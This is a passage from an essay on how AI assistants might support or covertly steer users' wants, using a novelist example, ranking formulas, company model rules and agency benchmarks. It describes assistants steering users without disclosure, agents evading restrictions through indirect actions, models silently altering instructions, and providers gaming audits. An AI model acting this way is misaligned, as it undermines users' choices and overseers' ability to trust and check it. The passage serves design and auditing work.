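An assistant need not avoid all influence on what people want. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people form many of their preferences by acting, using tools and dealing with others. Even choosing between two things can make people value the chosen one more. An honest remark that Amira's dialogue is better than her plots might lead her to write plays. The assistant's advice would be of little use if nothing she learned from it could affect what she wanted.

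Learning differs from engineered contentment in why a person's wants change. Suppose a good editor shows Amira where her novel doesn't work, and she gives it up. Her new attitude depends on a judgement about the book that she can test by rereading it. If the book had been better, the editor would have said so and she would probably have kept going. The steering assistant discourages her however good the chapters are, because it responds to how satisfied she will be once she stops caring.

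Persuasion can be acceptable. The editor may want very much to convince Amira, and may choose the clearest examples, as long as they are fair and a good answer from her could change the editor's mind. An assistant that argues for sleep can meet the same standard, provided it would also tell her about evidence that her late nights were doing no harm.

Some deliberate changes to what people want don't depend on new information. A writer who has had twenty rejections might ask an assistant to help her stop minding, or to help her lose the ambition. The aim is to make her more content, but she has chosen the change herself. Therapy often works this way, and a rule against every attempt to change what people want would forbid such therapy. Her request would not permit the assistant to decide which of her other ambitions she would be happier without.

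## Limits that can be built and tested

A provider that accepted all these arguments would still have to order Amira's feed tonight, and its formula has no place for her novel. The formula adds p, the chance that she engages with an item, to λW, the weighted prediction of how the item will affect her wellbeing. The arguments about rights, paternalism, manipulation and changing wants support six rules for rebuilding the software:

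1. Users write or approve the objective that the software pursues for them.
2. Wellbeing is a mode with a stated aim, never a hidden weight.
3. An assistant that pushes back does so openly and ties its reasons to the user's own goals.
4. Users can override any steering and switch it off.
5. The software does nothing through a user's accounts that she has not authorised.
6. Welfare estimates may inform advice but may not secretly filter it.

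Engineers can enforce some of these limits in code. Others depend on how a model behaves in conversation, which has to be tested because nobody can guarantee it in advance.

### A term for the user's purpose

The smallest repair is to add a third term:

score = p + λW + μG

G is how far an item serves a purpose that Amira has stated, and μ is the weight on it. Suppose the revision clinic has G = 0.5 and the other two items have 0. With the same invented values for p and W as before, the scores are:

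| Item | λ = 1, μ = 0 | λ = 1, μ = 1 | λ = 0, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision clinic for novelists | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Sleep guide | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Comedy clip | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The clinic now leads easily, though no weight on welfare could put it first without the purpose term. With λ = 1, it leads for any μ above 0.30. If Amira turns the welfare weight off, the clip overtakes the guide. The provider may regret this, but Amira might want to laugh for two minutes before she starts work.

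This is a small example of a *user-authored objective*, a target that the user has written, chosen or approved and can change. Laukkonen and colleagues include user authorship in their definition of positive alignment. They object to treating wellbeing as one quantity for software to maximise, and say users should remain able to decide which goals the software pursues. One person might want a system that simply follows instructions, while another might choose one that supports her long-term development.

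They extend the same capacity to communities, whose members may disagree. If Amira's writing group votes to have its shared assistant discourage work after midnight, the members have chosen that objective together, but she may have voted against it. The group can reasonably set rules for an assistant it pays for, but it can't authorise the assistant to manage her evenings outside the group.

Even when Amira alone writes the objective, she determines only part of G. She supplies the purpose, "finish the novel by March", and the software judges how well each item serves it. A provider that wanted her to sleep more could give a post called "Why rested novelists write better" a G of 0.9. She can catch this only if the feed shows her the judgement, for instance in a line under each post naming the purpose it is supposed to serve.

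Writing objectives also takes work, and many people won't do it. The provider needs some default for them, and any default will steer them. People who do write an objective may forget to change it when their plans change, so it should lapse after a while unless they renew it.

### Instructions in plain words

People are more likely to state a purpose if they can type it. A natural-language feed control lets Amira write "more about revision, and no comedy clips after 11 pm". The software has to apply that request to every post, probably by having a language model rate each post against it.

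Amira's sentence contains two kinds of request. A weight suits "more about revision", but it handles "no comedy clips" badly because that is a refusal. Suppose the software gives the clip a G of −0.2. With λ = 0 and μ = 1, the clip scores 0.20, still above the sleep guide at 0.10, so it stays in second place even though she refused it. The software should remove the clips before it ranks anything.

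Misreadings will be common. If a comic novelist posts about how she revises, the control might treat the post as comedy and hide just what Amira was looking for. The provider can reduce the damage by showing Amira how it has interpreted her request, with a few examples of posts it would now remove, before she accepts it. This takes time, and some people will find it tedious.

A control also has to change the feed, and people's impressions are poor evidence of whether it does. Someone who types a request may feel in charge of her feed for weeks without noticing that it has barely changed. The provider can test the control with users who have agreed to take part, by applying a random half of their new requests at once and the other half a week later. If the people who are still waiting see about as many unwanted posts as those whose requests are in force, the control has little or no effect.

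### Why a weight is not a limit

The purpose term doesn't guarantee that the clinic ranks first. With μ = 1, the sleep guide overtakes it once λ exceeds 2. The provider could also change the ranking by revising its wellbeing estimate, without touching either weight. If a bad week lowers the clinic's W from −0.10 to −0.50, its score falls to 0.30 and the guide leads again. Engagement can also displace the clinic. A post about a celebrity feud with p = 0.75 and no effect on wellbeing would beat the clinic's 0.70.

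Raising μ makes such reversals rarer, but it would also hide posts that Amira wants to see. At μ = 10, the clinic and every other post with the same G would score at least 5, and her sister's wedding photographs, which do nothing for the novel, would rank too far below them for her to see. People have several purposes at once and don't want every spare minute to serve just one of them.

A limit removes unauthorised actions, such as deleting a writing session, from the software's options before it compares their scores. In a real system, the important decision is where to put the check for authorisation.

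The provider could train the agent not to delete sessions without permission, but it is safer to have the calendar enforce the rule. Training only makes a behaviour more or less likely, and a model that follows the rule 99 times in 100 will still delete some sessions without permission. The provider can instead give the agent a credential that lets it read entries and propose changes, and have the calendar reject any deletion that Amira hasn't confirmed, however badly the agent was trained.

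Such checks take attention. If Amira has to confirm forty calendar changes a week, she will start tapping yes without reading, and her taps will become weak evidence that she authorised the changes. Narrow standing permissions help by reducing the number of checks. For example, she might let the agent move any session she has marked as flexible, by up to a day, without her confirmation.

An agent can also get round a check without breaking it. If it isn't allowed to delete the session, it might book a dentist's appointment at the same time, or email the friend she was going to write with and suggest another night. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec says that a model should not circumvent restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Designers can enforce part of this rule by limiting what the agent can book and send. But they can't list every indirect route in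 advance, so compliance will always depend partly on the model's behaviour.

Restricting an assistant's credentials cannot stop it from sounding discouraging in conversation. For that, the provider has to rely on what it tells users, how it trains the model and the results of its tests.

### Concierge, collaborator or coach

Anderson and colleagues would keep the ordinary assistant and offer the wellbeing mode alongside it. Users would choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the task through with them, and a coach challenges them. The paper argues that current assistants act as concierges for everybody, except when they refuse for safety reasons. These assistants can therefore only go along with a request or refuse it bluntly, and users have complained both when an assistant was too affirming and when it turned cold.

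Suppose Amira asks at midnight for an outline of her next scene. The concierge writes one, while the collaborator asks what the scene has to achieve. The coach might point out that she wants to finish by March and has cut most of what she wrote after 1 am, then ask whether she would rather start fresh in the morning. If she says no, it writes the outline.

Anderson and colleagues want every such challenge to come with a brief, non-moralising reason based on the user's stated goals and the evidence. An accurate account of her own editing would meet that standard, unlike a lecture on the value of health. The user can overrule the assistant, change the goal or switch roles.

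The requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because a determined provider can connect almost any advice to almost any goal. A coach can tell Amira "You'll write better if you sleep", which connects her bedtime to her novel, whether or not it is true of her. The coach is being honest only if it would also tell her when the drafts she wrote late at night turned out to be her best.

The paper's opening comparisons include mentors, therapists and a parent who does not give in to a child's every request for sweets. A parent may refuse because the child can't yet judge, but a competent adult resents that assumption. The paper's detailed proposal is better than this comparison because it gives the user the final say.

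It also includes several safeguards that a provider could adopt immediately:

- The provider describes each role in plain language, including when the assistant will challenge the user and how it handles uncertainty and risky requests.
- It discloses what each mode optimises, such as engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes.
- When the assistant notices a worrying pattern, it can name it, slow the conversation down and ask whether the user wants a different mode, before it suggests anything stronger.
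- After a major update, the provider repeats the same wellbeing tests to see whether the assistant now agrees or disagrees more than it did.

Disclosure matters because the role changes the assistant's priorities as well as its manner. Anderson and colleagues would let the weights on support, truthfulness, agency and other targets vary with the role, so Amira chooses a set of weights when she chooses a coach. Disclosure also matters when the assistant slows a conversation down. If it says that it is pausing and why, she can tell it to carry on, but if its replies take longer after midnight without explanation, the provider is steering her through what looks like a technical fault.

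Anderson and colleagues doubt that a new interface is enough for a mode of this kind, because a model trained for immediate approval will keep undermining it, so the provider has to change the training as well. The follow-up questions also require personal information from users and use up some of their goodwill, so the paper recommends collecting as little information as possible.

Anderson and colleagues concede that even when users opt in, defaults, labels and the framing of an interface can still steer them, and say that these choices need auditing too. The names of the modes alone could steer people. If the alternatives are "wellbeing" and "standard", someone who just wants her outline has to decline "wellbeing" to get it. "Coach" and "concierge" are better, since a person can want either without embarrassment. The off switch can also steer people, for instance if turning the mode off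 takes one tap in the morning and five at midnight.

### Keeping the estimate out of the review

Amira may want the provider to use what it knows about her sleep. Under the rule about advice, the assistant may tell her what it knows, but it must not use that knowledge to choose which strengths of chapter nine to mention.

A provider could build this separation with two components. One reviews the chapter and receives only the text, Amira's question and her stated goals. The other receives the welfare estimate and may add a labelled note, such as "You've slept under six hours on four nights this week." Amira can read the review and ignore the note, or switch the notes off.

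The separation makes the assistant a little less considerate. A friend who knew Amira was exhausted might save the worst criticism for the morning, and plenty of writers would be grateful. Amira can ask the reviewer to do the same, but it won't do so by default. The separation is also incomplete. A capable model could infer most of what the sleep records would show from a message full of typing errors sent at 1:30 am, so the provider still has to test whether its reviews change with the time of day.

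### What the companies have written

OpenAI's current Model Spec, its published rules for its models, has five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation for the other four: harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the agency value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

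Mowshowitz quotes passages that argue against two kinds of assistant. One follows instructions literally or seeks immediate approval, and so fails its users in situations they didn't foresee. The other "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and substitutes its own judgement for theirs. Instead, a model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and can raise these considerations with her. She still makes the decision, as in the example of the angry email.

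OpenAI has also said that it doesn't train models to obey only the instructions that fit the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A provider that set one welfare weight for everyone would be making a similar judgement about people's private lives.

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith give an example that fits Amira well. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concern but should try to fix it the user's way. The constitution is more specific about reliance than the passages from OpenAI's document. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as someone might who needs a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. It is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably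 infer that depending on it is not in their interest.

That last condition lets the model act, to some extent, on its own estimate. Suppose Amira has stopped sending chapters to the friend who also writes. Claude might infer that she now relies on it too much and suggest that she show him the next one. That seems fine, but it would not be fine for Claude to give weaker feedback in the hope that she would turn to him, which the constitution rules out elsewhere.

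The two texts leave different gaps. The constitution requires Claude to say when it is declining to help, but not why, so an assistant could openly refuse to plan a chapter at midnight and leave Amira to guess the reason. Anderson and colleagues would require a reason. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to avoid even white lies, but they let it keep its opinions to itself. Because Amira asked how chapter nine reads, a review that left out the assistant's praise for the ending would probably count as active deception. The case would be harder if her question had been less direct.

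Under OpenAI's new guidance on context, models should use what they know of a user's history without overgeneralising or overriding the details of her request. This addresses the behaviour Yang found, in which assistants put their picture of an executive ahead of his latest instruction. But as Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should also work that history in silently or naturally where it can. This is convenient when the assistant remembers which tense Amira writes in, but the rule about advice forbids it from silently using its memory that she is tired.

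Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email may be one of these obvious examples, because most people who wait an hour are glad they did. But Amira has had months to reconsider and still wants to write.

He also contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer judgement to rules, but they acknowledge that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. They think rules make most sense where errors are serious enough for predictability to be critical. Sending email in someone's name or giving up her place in a catalogue seems to meet that condition, so their reasoning supports a firm rule for accounts even if tone is left to judgement.

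Neither company promises that its models will comply. Anthropic says Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

### Measuring support for agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 language models support users' agency, defined as the capacity to willfully shape one's future through action. For each of six behaviours, the model GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and scored them for quality, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones. Another model, o3, then graded the tested models' replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault on a list. For example, a reply lost seven points if it gave away the answer to a student who had asked to work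 it out themselves.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Makes a request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an odd value ahead of a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and plans to act on it | 39.2% |
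| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Avoiding value manipulation is the tested behaviour closest to Amira's concern. The users in these tests care strongly about things like palindromes, and a model scores well if it accepts the value and helps, but loses points if it steers them back towards the money. Anthropic's models gave the most support for agency overall but the least on this behaviour, averaging 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. AlShikh's later finding that Claude models often altered business instructions without saying so is consistent with this, though the models and tasks were different. A model that steers users away from unusual values may also have trouble accepting that someone prefers reading a novel to sleeping.

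The six scores measure different qualities. To score well on important decisions, a model has to resist a user who has explicitly asked it to decide. This is defensible when someone wants a chatbot to tell her in one message whether to quit her job, but it conflicts with letting users choose the assistant's role, since a person may knowingly delegate a decision. xAI's models did well on the four behaviours that mostly reward following instructions and worst on the two that most require pushing back. An average would hide this difference, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

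People also disagree about such judgements. In a separate study, 468 people graded 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with their average grade was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The automated grader therefore looks reasonable, but people have no settled standard for it to match.

Scores can also fall from one generation of models to the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. All the models in the study are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about today's assistants. But the drop is a good reason for providers to repeat their tests after every update.

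The main limitation is that each test consists of one message and one reply. An assistant that slowly wore down Amira's interest in her book could get full marks every night. *CogManip*, the newer benchmark, comes closer to her situation because it covers conversations about life choices. But testing for slow steering requires watching the same people, or convincing simulations of them, over a long period.

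### Comparing behaviour with the stated aim

An auditor can also test whether a provider's models follow the provider's own published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 20 test prompts for each of the 118 statements in their rules. A model from the same company judged the replies. This is a lenient test, since each company supplies the rules, the model being tested and the judge. Anthropic's models still complied only 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad replies, so these figures don't measure how often the models comply in ordinary use.

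Some of the failures came from the wording of the rules. One OpenAI rule told models to prevent imminent harm but also to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer about their lack of expertise, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency. A vague or clumsy rule can make a good reply look like a violation, and presumably it can also hide a bad one. A rule such as "In ordinary mode, we do not lower any post because of its predicted effect on your sleep" is much easier to audit than "We support your wellbeing", which is almost impossible to check.

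An auditor with access to the ranker could check that second promise by replaying one evening's posts with λ set to zero. If the order changes, the welfare weight was still active. But a provider could pass this test by leaving λ at zero and retraining p on survey answers about wellbeing. The ranking could stay much the same, because the welfare estimate would now be part of the prediction of engagement. The auditor therefore needs to know the weights and what the provider trained each prediction on.

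Outsiders can test an assistant without such access. They could randomly assign accounts to send it chapters at either 9 pm or 1 am, and count how often it mentions a real strength. If it does so for 70% of chapters at 9 pm and 50% at 1 am, about 93 chapters at each hour would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could also submit a good chapter and a deliberately weakened version. A fair reviewer will judge the weakened version more harshly, while an assistant that is steering the writer towards stopping will discourage her about both.

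Detecting a loss of interest that builds up over months needs a longer trial, with volunteers who say at the start what they are working towards. If 20% of people normally dropped their project within six months and 25% did so with the wellbeing mode on, detecting the difference would take about 1,100 people in each group. Some people would stop for good reasons, perhaps because the assistant showed them something true about their work, so the researchers would also have to ask why they stopped and check what the assistant had told them.
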